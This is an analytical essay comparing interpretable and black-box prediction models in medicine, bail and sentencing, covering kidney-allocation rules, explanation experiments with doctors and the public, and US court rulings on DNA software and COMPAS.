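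A three-point gap in AUC could thus mean 90 more missed patients per 1,000. Under the same assumptions, the gap between 0.917 and 0.900 would mean about 50 more.

These figures are rough. At a threshold of 13 points, the improved score caught 34% of high-risk patients while flagging 2% of low-risk ones, whereas the bell-curve assumption predicts it would catch 44%. The calculation still shows why regulators shouldn't treat two models as equal just because their AUCs round to the same first decimal place.

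A hospital that uses the existing score could make fewer errors by switching to the improved one, even without adopting XGBoost. At a threshold of 6 points, both scores caught 95% of high-risk patients, but the existing score flagged 46% of low-risk patients and the improved score flagged 33%.

### Where the extra errors occur

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) found that interpretable rules did almost as well as a black box on most cases but much worse on a few. They studied kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, but the kidney deteriorates while they search, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient. An organisation can depart from the order to place a difficult kidney sooner, but this disadvantages the patients it passes over.

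The models predict whether anyone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues count needlessly departing from the order as half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue. A kidney should therefore stay in the queue if its probability of early acceptance is at least 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds.

The system combines two interpretable models, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for the probability of early acceptance among the kidneys it covers. A model decides only if its whole interval lies above or below two thirds. If just one model decides, the system follows it. If neither does, or if they disagree, the system defers the kidney to a person or a more complex model. In the experiment, XGBoost decided the deferred cases.

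The table compares the rules with XGBoost on 21,574 test kidneys. The last column shows how much the rules raised the average loss, which weights each error by its seriousness.

| Which interpretable models decided | Share of kidneys | XGBoost's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Extra cost of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in agreement | 79.4% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 4.8% |
| Only the decision tree | 7.8% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 28.0% |
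| Only the rule set | 6.4% | 65.3% | 60.6% | 20.0% |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | 70.4% | none | none |

The system cost 9.1% more than XGBoost alone. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14% of kidneys on which only one interpretable model decided. If the system had deferred those kidneys to XGBoost as well, the extra cost would have been about 3%, and the rules would still have handled almost four fifths of the kidneys.

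This study also gives a direct count of missed cases. The test data included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that had gone unused. At the same threshold, XGBoost flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement and the rule-based system flagged 1,920, so the rules missed 159 more. Some of these kidneys might have gone unused even with a flag. The researchers split the donors at random, so the study doesn't show how well either approach would work on donors from a later period.

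The models learned from past decisions, which may have been wrong. One rule would remove certain kidneys from the queue because the donor had high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, but recent studies suggest that such kidneys often work well after transplantation. An AI agent that compared 113 of the rules with the medical literature proposed reconsidering this one and seven others. XGBoost's higher accuracy means only that it matched past outcomes more often, so some of its advantage could come from reproducing mistaken decisions more often.

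### Images, text and open-ended diagnosis

Simple models do badly on raw images. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Lukas lists a score of 0.58 for an older, simpler method and 0.91 for a modern neural network. Interpretable image models therefore usually contain a deep network, as does the prototype network that compares parts of birds. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that some of these models were as accurate as the same networks without the interpretable design. This result is encouraging, but it predates the large models of 2025 and 2026.

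A rule list or point score needs a fixed set of facts and outcomes, which a patient's written history doesn't supply. The strongest systems for working with these histories in 2026 are large language models. A study tested one of them, OpenAI's o1, on real emergency cases, including a patient with a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model correctly identified from the medical records that lupus-related heart inflammation could explain the patient's symptoms. A point score could have done the same only if someone had anticipated the question and built a score for it.

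In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's system and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that the system scored 83% to the physicians' 36% on very hard cases, and 80% to their 47% on more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

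The study compares a black box with doctors, so it isn't evidence that the black box performs better than an interpretable model. Its results do show what could be lost under a general ban on black boxes, because no interpretable system with similar results is available to replace this one. For the same reason, Rudin's first proposal would not ban this black box.

### Do simple models hold up better when conditions change?

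Lukas argues that complicated models fail more often in medicine, finance and public policy because conditions there keep changing. A flexible model learns temporary patterns along with lasting ones, while a simple model can't represent most of the temporary ones. If this is right, comparisons on patients from the same hospital and period as the training data exaggerate the advantage of black boxes.

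The main medical test uses 68,546 intensive care stays. Lukas trained a neural network and a logistic regression with nine inputs on stays from 2008 to 2014, then tested both on later stays.

| Model | AUC on training data, 2008–2014 | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |

Lukas judges the logistic regression better because its AUC did not fall between the first period and the last, while the neural network's fell by 0.194. But the neural network had the higher AUC in all three periods. A hospital choosing between them in 2017 would have missed fewer patients with the network, if AUC is a good guide to performance at the hospital's chosen threshold. Much of the network's drop is probably due to overfitting, since its first-period AUC of 0.954 was measured on its training cases. Separating overfitting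 from changes over time would require a test on unused cases from 2008 to 2014.

On loan records, the simple model's lowest AUC in any period was 0.674, slightly higher than the most complicated model's 0.671.

Lukas also collected published comparisons from 15 fields. In ten of these, conditions were judged unstable, and the simple model "won" in eight. Three of the eight wins are weak evidence that simple models make fewer errors:

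- Intensive care counts as a win although the neural network scored higher.
- For rearrest, COMPAS tied with the two-variable rule, and COMPAS isn't a complicated model.
- For sepsis, a simple bedside score beat Epic's model by 0.74 to 0.63. This was apparently the first version of Epic's model, which was itself a form of logistic regression.

The collection may also be unrepresentative. Lukas included only fields in which researchers had published tests under changed conditions, and acknowledges that this leaves out areas, such as language, where complicated models clearly perform better. Lukas argues that selective reporting biases the collection against the paper's conclusion, because researchers are more likely to publish such a test of a complicated model when the model does well. That may be true of developers testing their own products. But outside researchers also have a reason to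 publish when a famous model fails, as Epic's did, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

Simple models can fail badly too, as Eniolade's logistic regression for kidney disease did in Boston. In the heart-transplant study, the best additive models and the best black boxes performed about equally well on later patients, even though the mix of patients receiving transplants had changed.

Lukas recommends a sensible case-by-case test. A developer fits a simple model and a complicated one to the same data, tests both under changed conditions, and adopts the complicated one only if it is better by a margin chosen in advance. The test compares the models' scores after the change, not how far each score fell. In the intensive-care example, the neural network led first by 0.024 and then by 0.021, so it would pass if the hospital had required a margin of 0.01 but fail if it had required 0.05.

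## If a black box has a proven error rate, is interpretability still needed?

A proven error limit shows that a black box works well enough on average, but it doesn't help a doctor tell which outputs are wrong or give a prisoner a way to dispute a score. An interpretable model might do both. In the main experiments on this, however, people who could see how a model worked were no better at catching its mistakes and were sometimes worse. So the best reason to want interpretability alongside a proven error rate is that it lets people challenge decisions about themselves, which matters more in courts than in most of medicine.

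### The case for relying on tests

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited these drugs to argue that medicine already accepts black boxes, as long as careful testing shows that they work. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients get some other benefit in return. Doctors can follow a simpler model's calculation, but if the model misses more cancers, more patients die.

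The history of medicine gives some support to this argument. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the cancer from coming back. Anyone could follow the reasoning, but clinical trials showed that it was wrong.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, reach a similar position because they distrust post hoc explanations. They think such explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing why the software gave its answer. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. They would rather have regulators assess how well the software performs when its intended users work with it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing how the trials were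 designed, because they trust the experts who examined the results.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are also sceptical of explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people study a model in general, but not that they help with a single patient. A doctor often has only intuition for judging whether an explanation for one patient makes sense.

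The comparison with drugs is limited because a model's accuracy can drop when another hospital in the same city starts using it, while researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over, as Grote (2023) points out in *The Allure of Simplicity*. One model outperformed expert eye doctors during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the photographs impossible to grade. Retesting the model at each hospital would deal with this problem, and an interpretable model would have been no better at reading dark photographs.

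Cinà and colleagues think diagnostic software is more like an X-ray machine than a pill. Anyone can take a pill, but hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator of a complex device has to control the ways it can fail.

London's argument is about how many errors a model makes. People also want interpretability so that they can find errors and so that those affected by a decision can learn the reasons for it. Each purpose needs different evidence. Testing whether interpretability reduces errors requires comparing decisions made with an interpretable model to those made with a black box, preferably in a randomised trial. Testing whether it helps people catch errors requires showing them wrong outputs and counting how many they reject. Whether a court or hospital owes someone reasons is a moral and legal question that no experiment can answer, but a study can check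 whether the reasons are true and whether people can use them to correct a mistake.

### Does interpretability lead to fewer errors?

A 5% error limit on software doesn't limit the errors of the people who use it. If a doctor overrules the software in 10% of cases, up to 15% of the final decisions could be wrong, because all the outputs the doctor overrules might be correct. If the doctor overruled it only when it was wrong, the final error rate would be below the software's.

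Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, since the result depends on what doctors do with its output. They cite research in which experts kept rejecting an algorithm's good advice, especially when the algorithm seemed opaque. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image and said it didn't have to be very accurate. A less accurate model that doctors understand and use could therefore help more patients than a more accurate one they ignore, in which case preferring the accurate black box could also be a lethal prejudice.

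Hatherley and colleagues are right that software's accuracy on its own doesn't show how well doctors will do when they use it. That is a reason to test doctors and software together, but not a reason for interpretability in particular. In the Swedish mammography trial, which did test them together, radiologists found a larger share of cancers with AI support than without it, whether or not they understood how the software worked. Hatherley and colleagues don't cite a trial in which doctors did better with an interpretable model than with a more accurate black box.

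#### Brain scans

Most experiments with doctors compare a black box with the same black box plus an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the software's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map.

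With 875 readings at each stage, the prediction added about 46 correct answers and the map about seven. The map's effect was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could have missed a small benefit. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the scans again. In the chest X-ray experiment that supporters of post hoc explanations cite, saliency maps added 4.7 percentage points, so their value probably depends on the task. Neither experiment included an interpretable model.

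#### A bail score in Wisconsin

For judges, the best evidence is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either sets cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, or accepts a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It scores the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a violent one from a few facts about the person's age and criminal history. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is therefore much closer to an interpretable model than to a black box.

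Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data.

| | Judge didn't see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
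| Judge set cash bail (all cases) | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the PSA raised the rate of agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, but judges set cash bail about as often as before and their error rate didn't change.

The researchers couldn't count the judge's errors because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond (the problem of selective labels), but random assignment let them estimate the difference in errors between the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the PSA, the judge gives 750 of them signature bonds, and 150 of those people commit a crime. With the PSA, the judge gives 760 signature bonds, and 140 of those people commit a crime. Let *N* be the number in each group who would not commit a crime on a signature bond. *N* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants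 were assigned at random.

The judge makes an error by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. In this invented example, the judge makes 150 + (*N* − 600) errors without the PSA and 140 + (*N* − 620) with it, so the PSA prevents 30 errors whatever *N* is. In the real trial, the difference was about zero.

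Always following the PSA would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The PSA's error rate was significantly higher for missed court dates and for violent crime, partly because it was harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, and did so more often than the judge for people who would have committed no crime without bail. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, but the analysis dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about 2026 models.

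These error rates give one needless cash bail the same weight as one missed crime. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found the PSA's recommendations too severe unless a county considers crimes and missed court dates sufficiently harmful. It also found hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

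The judge may have done better than the PSA because of facts that the tool ignores. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah and takes account of one possible source of such facts, the affidavits in which police state their grounds for an arrest.

The Wisconsin result fits the wider literature. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on bail, sentencing and parole and concludes that AI tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions so far. The Wisconsin trial shows that a simple score with a fixed formula doesn't necessarily improve a judge's decisions. Because no group of judges in the trial used a black box, it can't show whether judges would have done better or worse with one.

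### Does it help people find the errors?

Suppose software has a proven error rate of 5% and a doctor is wrong about 15% of patients. Their errors are independent, and the only possible answers are "ill" and "healthy". They will disagree about 18.5% of patients, and the software will be right in 77% of those disagreements (0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25%, out of 18.5%). A doctor who knows only the two error rates should therefore always follow the software, so 5% of patients will get the wrong answer. If the doctor could tell who was right in each disagreement, the only errors left would be the ones both make, which affect 0.75% of patients.

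This is a large potential benefit, and an average error rate can't provide it. Grote objects that London's approach leaves doctors little to do but defer to the software. He cites studies in which wrong outputs misled clinicians, and notes that junior doctors who defer to software may never become experts.

Whether a model's reasons help probably depends on the kind of data. Cinà and colleagues point out that a saliency map can highlight a kidney without showing whether the model recognised it as a kidney, whereas each input in a patient's records has a clear meaning. If the software based its prediction on glucose and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense for this patient and may notice that one of the values is wrong.

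#### Examining the model before anyone uses it

Knowing a model's reasons can also expose a fault in the whole model. Grote describes a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The models were highly accurate on test images, but many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A valid error limit for those images would not have applied at a hospital that positioned its patients differently.

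Cinà and colleagues call this kind of danger "loss of control" and argue that clinical validation alone can't prevent it. They point out that medical trials are slow and expensive, often study unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Developers could avoid some of this expense by discarding implausible models before a trial. Doctors who see the reasons for each prediction might also notice new faults between formal tests.

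This argument is convincing for a single test, but less so for repeated testing. A hospital that checks the true diagnosis for a random sample of patients every month can detect a rise in errors without understanding the model.

But some faults don't show up in any test on existing records. The clearest example is the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk. The model was right about patients who received the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. People noticed the problem because of a readable rule.

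#### Catching mistakes case by case

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can see a model's workings are better at spotting its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two facts about an apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Each model was a weighted sum, and the researchers showed the weights to half of these participants. The remaining participants had no model. The two models gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented them. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw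 its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen because both models would price it too high. They added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the weights, including this one, corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It rose to about a third in the second experiment, which had 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

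These participants understood the model. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-fact model with hidden weights. At least for members of the public, this counts against Hatherley and colleagues' suggestion that people will ignore a model because they can't see inside it.

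People with any of the models estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the models priced too high, people without a model made better estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself, and their last two experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared among participants who saw a note that an apartment was unusual. A hospital could use both remedies with a black box by having doctors record their own diagnosis first and having the software flag patients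 whose records are unusual.

The experiments are limited as evidence about medicine. The participants were not experts and had little at stake, and the result rests on one or two unusual apartments. A specialist might recognise a wrong weight more easily. The experiments also tested people who saw the weights again with every case, rather than experts who examined a model carefully before anyone used it. That kind of examination exposed the asthma rule, so the case for interpretability is stronger for reviewing a model than for checking its individual outputs.

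#### Why trust is the wrong measure

Many studies of explanations don't measure whether people find errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, participants received only correct advice, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have had a perfect score.

In other studies, people report how much they trust or understand the software. In one study rated highly in the 2026 review, of three kinds of explanation, 118 non-experts preferred the kind that describes a change that would have reversed the result. In another, 97 clinicians gave a type of saliency map high marks for trust and clarity. High trust is harmful when the software is wrong, so these ratings don't show whether explanations make decisions safer.

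Displaying the software's uncertainty can also direct attention to likely errors, and it works with a black box. If a prediction set lists four diagnoses, the doctor knows that the case is hard. But an incorrect set with a single diagnosis looks the same as a correct one, so the doctor gets no warning of the errors that are most likely to mislead.

#### How simple does the model have to be?

Grote mentions the apartment experiments as a reason for caution, since people missed faults even in very simple models. He still thinks interpretable models are the most promising answer to the problem of black boxes in medicine. He doubts that fully readable models, such as regressions and small decision trees, can replace the best neural networks where those perform extremely well, as with medical images. He has more hope for neural networks with interpretable parts.

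Grote's main example is a prototype network that judges whether a lump on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps in some of its training images. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. He notes that the study didn't establish how much accuracy the network loses compared with an unrestricted one, or whether it helps radiologists avoid mistakes. He also questions whether a map built into a network's last layers is more faithful than one added afterwards.

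Grote prefers a less impressive but stable model to one that is usually brilliant but sometimes goes badly wrong. This is reasonable, but interpretability doesn't guarantee stability. The hospital would have to test the model in several places to establish that it is stable.

### Does it give people reasons they can use?

Suppose a prison system uses a black box to decide whether each prisoner goes to an open prison, with more freedom, or a closed one. To test it, officials take 1,000 past prisoners whom a careful review panel judged suitable for open prison. The black box would have sent 38 of them to a closed prison, which is just few enough to prove, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly sends at most 5% of suitable prisoners there.

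The next year, the software assesses 1,000 suitable and 1,000 unsuitable prisoners. It sends 40 of the suitable ones and 950 of the unsuitable ones to closed prisons. One of the 40 is there because a clerk entered another man's fight in his file. The 5% limit is still valid because the test records also contained clerical errors, so the limit already allows for them.

The prisoner asks why he is in a closed prison. The official answers that the software has passed its test and that only 40 of the 990 people it sent to closed prisons, or 4%, don't belong there. Both statements are true, and the second suggests that the software is very likely right about him. If he can see his file, he may find the fight recorded there and prove that he wasn't involved. But he can't show that the record affected the decision, because he doesn't know how the software used it.

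With a published point score, he could. If prisoners with eight or more points go to a closed prison, and he has nine, three of them for the fight, then his correct total is six. He can do the subtraction himself, and the official can't dispute it.

The prison system could also keep the black box and run it again with the fight removed. Babic and colleagues recommend something similar for hospitals, where doctors and patients could ask for the software's output with different inputs. They suggest this mainly to build trust, but it would also show whether a mistake had changed a decision. Rerunning the software would have helped Glenn Rodríguez, who found the wrong answer on his COMPAS form but couldn't calculate his correct score.

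A person can contest a wrong input without an interpretable model if someone is obliged to rerun the software. But a prisoner has to suspect that an entry is wrong before asking for a rerun, which is hard if the software uses hundreds of entries, whereas a short point score shows which facts to check. A rerun also doesn't let anyone object to the rule itself. If a point score gives three points for any fight, however old, a prisoner can argue that a fight 15 years ago shouldn't count as much as one last month. With a black box, the prisoner and the official might not know that old and recent fights count equally.

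Babic and colleagues accept that some medical decisions also call for a rule that people can read. They want to judge most diagnostic software, such as a neural network that detects irregular heartbeats, by its results. But if software decided which patients with kidney damage could use a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. A patient who loses a place to someone else has a claim to know the rule in advance and to see that it applied equally to everyone.

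They don't say how much accuracy they would give up to be able to check the result. If the prison's point score sent 60 prisoners who were suitable for open prison to closed prisons, and a black box sent only 40, another 20 people would lose their freedom of movement so that everyone could check the result. But the comparison should also include appeals. If prisoners could get 30 of the point score's 60 errors corrected, but only five of the black box's 40, the point score would leave 30 people in the wrong prison and the black box 35. A test of the software alone would favour the black box because it would leave out corrections made on appeal.

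## What do courts ask about an algorithm's error rate and its workings?

American judges are supposed to consider a method's error rate before they let a jury hear expert evidence based on it, but no rule sets a maximum. When defendants have asked to see how secret software works, courts have mostly refused and relied on test results. These requirements apply only to trials, so they don't cover the risk scores judges use for bail and sentencing.

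### Daubert and Rule 702

The leading test for expert evidence comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court case about which scientific testimony to admit in a lawsuit over birth defects allegedly caused by an anti-nausea drug. The Court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers by asking whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. Judges can weigh these factors freely, and a method can pass even if its error rate is unknown.

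Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last requirement is separate because a DNA program could be reliable for two-person mixtures but unreliable for the five-person mixture found at a particular crime scene.

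The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony meets these requirements. Rule 702 was amended in 2023 to say this explicitly because many courts had been leaving the requirements for juries to weigh, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

This is far from a guarantee with a stated α and δ. Rule 702 sets no limit on the error rate, and "more likely than not" is a low standard of proof. If a judge treated that standard as a failure probability of 50%, seven error-free test cases would be enough to show an error rate of at most 10%, compared with 29 at the usual 5%. Judges don't reason this way, but the rule doesn't specify how large a test should be.

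Some states, including New York and Pennsylvania, still use the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), under which judges consider only whether the relevant scientists generally accept the method. Error rates matter indirectly, because scientists presumably wouldn't accept a method that is often wrong.

### Testing the examiner as a black box

Many forensic methods had no measured error rate when *Daubert* was decided. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two cartridge cases under a microscope and judges whether the same gun fired both. The examiner can describe the marks but has no formula that another person could check.

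In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers advising the White House, recommended treating such an examiner as a black box. In a *black-box study*, researchers give many examiners pairs of samples whose true source the researchers know, then score the answers without considering the reasoning. Researchers test a model on held-out data in the same way.

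PCAST found only one well-designed study of this kind for firearms, run by the Ames Laboratory for the Defense Department. Each of 218 examiners compared 15 sets of cartridge cases, and in ten of the sets the cases came from different guns. On those ten sets, they correctly ruled out a match 1,421 times, wrongly declared a match 22 times and called 735 comparisons inconclusive.

PCAST left out the inconclusive answers and calculated an error rate of 22 in 1,443, or about 1 in 66, with a 95% upper bound of 1 in 46, or 2.2%. It wanted courts to hear upper bounds as well as estimates. It still concluded that the evidence for firearms comparison was inadequate, because a method needs more than one such study and this one had not appeared in a scientific journal.

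Counting inconclusive answers as correct lowers the error rate to 1.0%, while counting them as errors raises it to 35%. Leaving them out is reasonable when an examiner has declared a match, because the jury wants to know how often definite answers are wrong. But examiners who know they are being tested may call hard comparisons inconclusive more often than they do at work, which would make their definite answers look too reliable in the study.

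The average also hides differences between examiners. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 errors. Those five declared a false match in 40% of their 50 different-gun comparisons, while the other 213 did so in about 0.1% of theirs. Because the errors cluster, the 1,443 answers are not independent, and the true upper bound is higher than 2.2%. A defendant would need to know whether the examiner in the case is one of the few who make most of the errors, which a study of the whole profession can't show. Software has an advantage here because it doesn't vary between laboratories that run the same version with the same settings.

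In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court considered at length black-box studies of firearms examiners and the examiners' inconclusive answers. It ruled that an examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun, and could have said only that the marks were consistent with that gun.

### Secret DNA software

Most rulings on secret software at trial concern probabilistic genotyping programs, which interpret mixed DNA samples. The best known is TrueAllele, which Mark Perlin's company Cybergenetics sells. It computes a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did.

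In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld the murder conviction of Kevin Foley, a state trooper. Three experts had analysed DNA from under the victim's fingernails. An FBI scientist calculated a figure of 13,000, a second expert 23 million, and Perlin, using TrueAllele, 189 billion. Foley argued that the jury should not have heard Perlin's figure because outside scientists couldn't examine the program. The judges answered that scientists can validate a program without its source code (the instructions its programmers wrote), and they relied on peer-reviewed validation research. Garrett and Rudin note that the judges also accepted that it "would not be possible to market" TrueAllele if it were available for free.

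Validation research can support a figure like 13,000 much better than one like 189 billion. If a program's likelihood ratios are correct, their average among strangers is at most 1. (Each possible DNA result adds to this average its probability for a stranger multiplied by its ratio, which equals its probability for a true contributor. Those probabilities can't add up to more than 1.) So at most one stranger in 13,000 can get a ratio of 13,000 or higher, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. By the rule of three, a laboratory could check this claim with about 39,000 independent comparisons in which no stranger scored that high. Checking the same claim for 189 billion would take about 570 billion comparisons. For the part of the figure that testing can't support, the jury has to trust the program's assumptions, which an outside expert would want to examine.

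New York's highest court accepted TrueAllele under the *Frye* test in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). The defence pointed out that the software was secret and that its developer had taken part in many of the validation studies. The judges called this a "legitimate concern" but thought the test results and other scientists' acceptance of the method outweighed it. Garrett and Rudin object that courts that reason this way rely on the company's own studies and then require the defence to show a "particularized" need for access. That need is hard to show because the defence can't usually point to a fault in code it hasn't seen.

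A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021), also about TrueAllele. Prosecutors wanted to use the program's analysis of DNA from a gun and a ski mask. The judges reasoned that programmers can implement sound science badly, so studies of the science aren't enough to show that the software is reliable. They ordered the company to let defence experts examine the source code before the trial judge decided whether to admit the results. A protective order would bar the experts from sharing the code.

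#### New York City's own program

The strongest evidence for the New Jersey approach comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program that New York City's medical examiner's office built and used in criminal cases. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code to the defence in *United States v. Johnson*. A defence expert found that under some conditions the program left part of the DNA data out of its calculations without users necessarily knowing. The office stopped using the program for new cases soon afterwards. It had other reasons to modernise its methods, so the timing alone doesn't prove that disclosure caused the change.

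In *People v. Thompson* (2019), a New York trial judge described the tool as a "black box" that no independent expert could examine. Garrett and Rudin report that the judge ruled it had been a mistake to rely on the tool's results and suggested reviewing convictions that depended on them. The judge added that, when four or more people had contributed to a sample, the chance of an incorrect conclusion was above 50% by some estimates.

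The two problems called for different remedies. A black-box test with enough four-person mixtures would reveal an error rate above 50% on them, without anyone reading the code. Discarded data is harder to detect from outside because it may change the results in only a few cases, which a modest test could easily miss. So a court that accepts validation studies without access to the code, as in *Foley* and *Wakefield*, can learn how often a program fails in tested conditions but may not learn that the defendant's sample meets a rare condition in which it fails.

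### Bail and sentencing

Federal Rule of Evidence 1101 exempts sentencing, bail and probation decisions from nearly all the rules of evidence, and states generally have similar exemptions. A judge can therefore use a risk score in these decisions without holding a *Daubert* hearing or asking for an error rate. The main legal limit is due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which includes a right not to be sentenced on false information.

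Eric Loomis relied on that right in *State v. Loomis* (2016). He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

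The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the scores' inputs, which came from his own answers and public records, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The court cited validation studies from other states as evidence that COMPAS worked, but acknowledged that Wisconsin had not completed one for its own population.

The justices also required written warnings for judges who receive COMPAS scores. The warnings state that the company won't disclose how it weights the factors, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that Wisconsin has not validated the tool locally, and that some studies have raised concerns about how it treats minority defendants. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

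These safeguards are weak. Checking the inputs helps only if a person can also show that an error mattered, as Glenn Rodríguez discovered. The warnings also contain no numbers, so a judge who reads that a score may be less accurate for minority defendants doesn't know whether to lower it by one point or four, or ignore it. A validation study on Wisconsin defendants, with an upper bound on wrong "high risk" labels for each group, would have been far more useful.

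Oddly, the law is strictest at trial, where a DNA result is usually one of several pieces of evidence and a jury must be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. In a brief bail hearing, a risk score may be a large part of what the judge knows about a defendant, and there is often no time to bring in an expert. Someone therefore needs to have checked the evidence of the score's reliability before the hearing.

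### The right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin want courts and legislatures to recognise a right to interpretable models in all criminal cases. The government would bear the burden of proof, and would need strong evidence to justify using AI against a defendant that lawyers, judges and jurors can't fully understand. They add that they aren't recommending that criminal courts use AI at all.

Garrett and Rudin draw on three areas of constitutional and evidence law. The first is the right to a fair trial, which includes the right to contest the prosecution's evidence. Criminal justice data contain many errors, and Garrett and Rudin argue that lawyers and judges can't detect them, or even understand what a recommendation means, unless they can follow how the model works. Prosecutors must also give the defence any important evidence in its favour. Knowing that a wrong entry had raised a defendant's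 score would help the defence, but with a black-box model the prosecutor may not know it either.

Their equal-protection argument concerns defendants who claim racial discrimination by the state. These defendants usually have to prove that officials treated them differently on purpose, which is very hard if they can't see which facts a model used. With a readable model, they can see at once whether it uses race or an obvious substitute, such as a postcode, though this doesn't settle whether the outcomes are fair.

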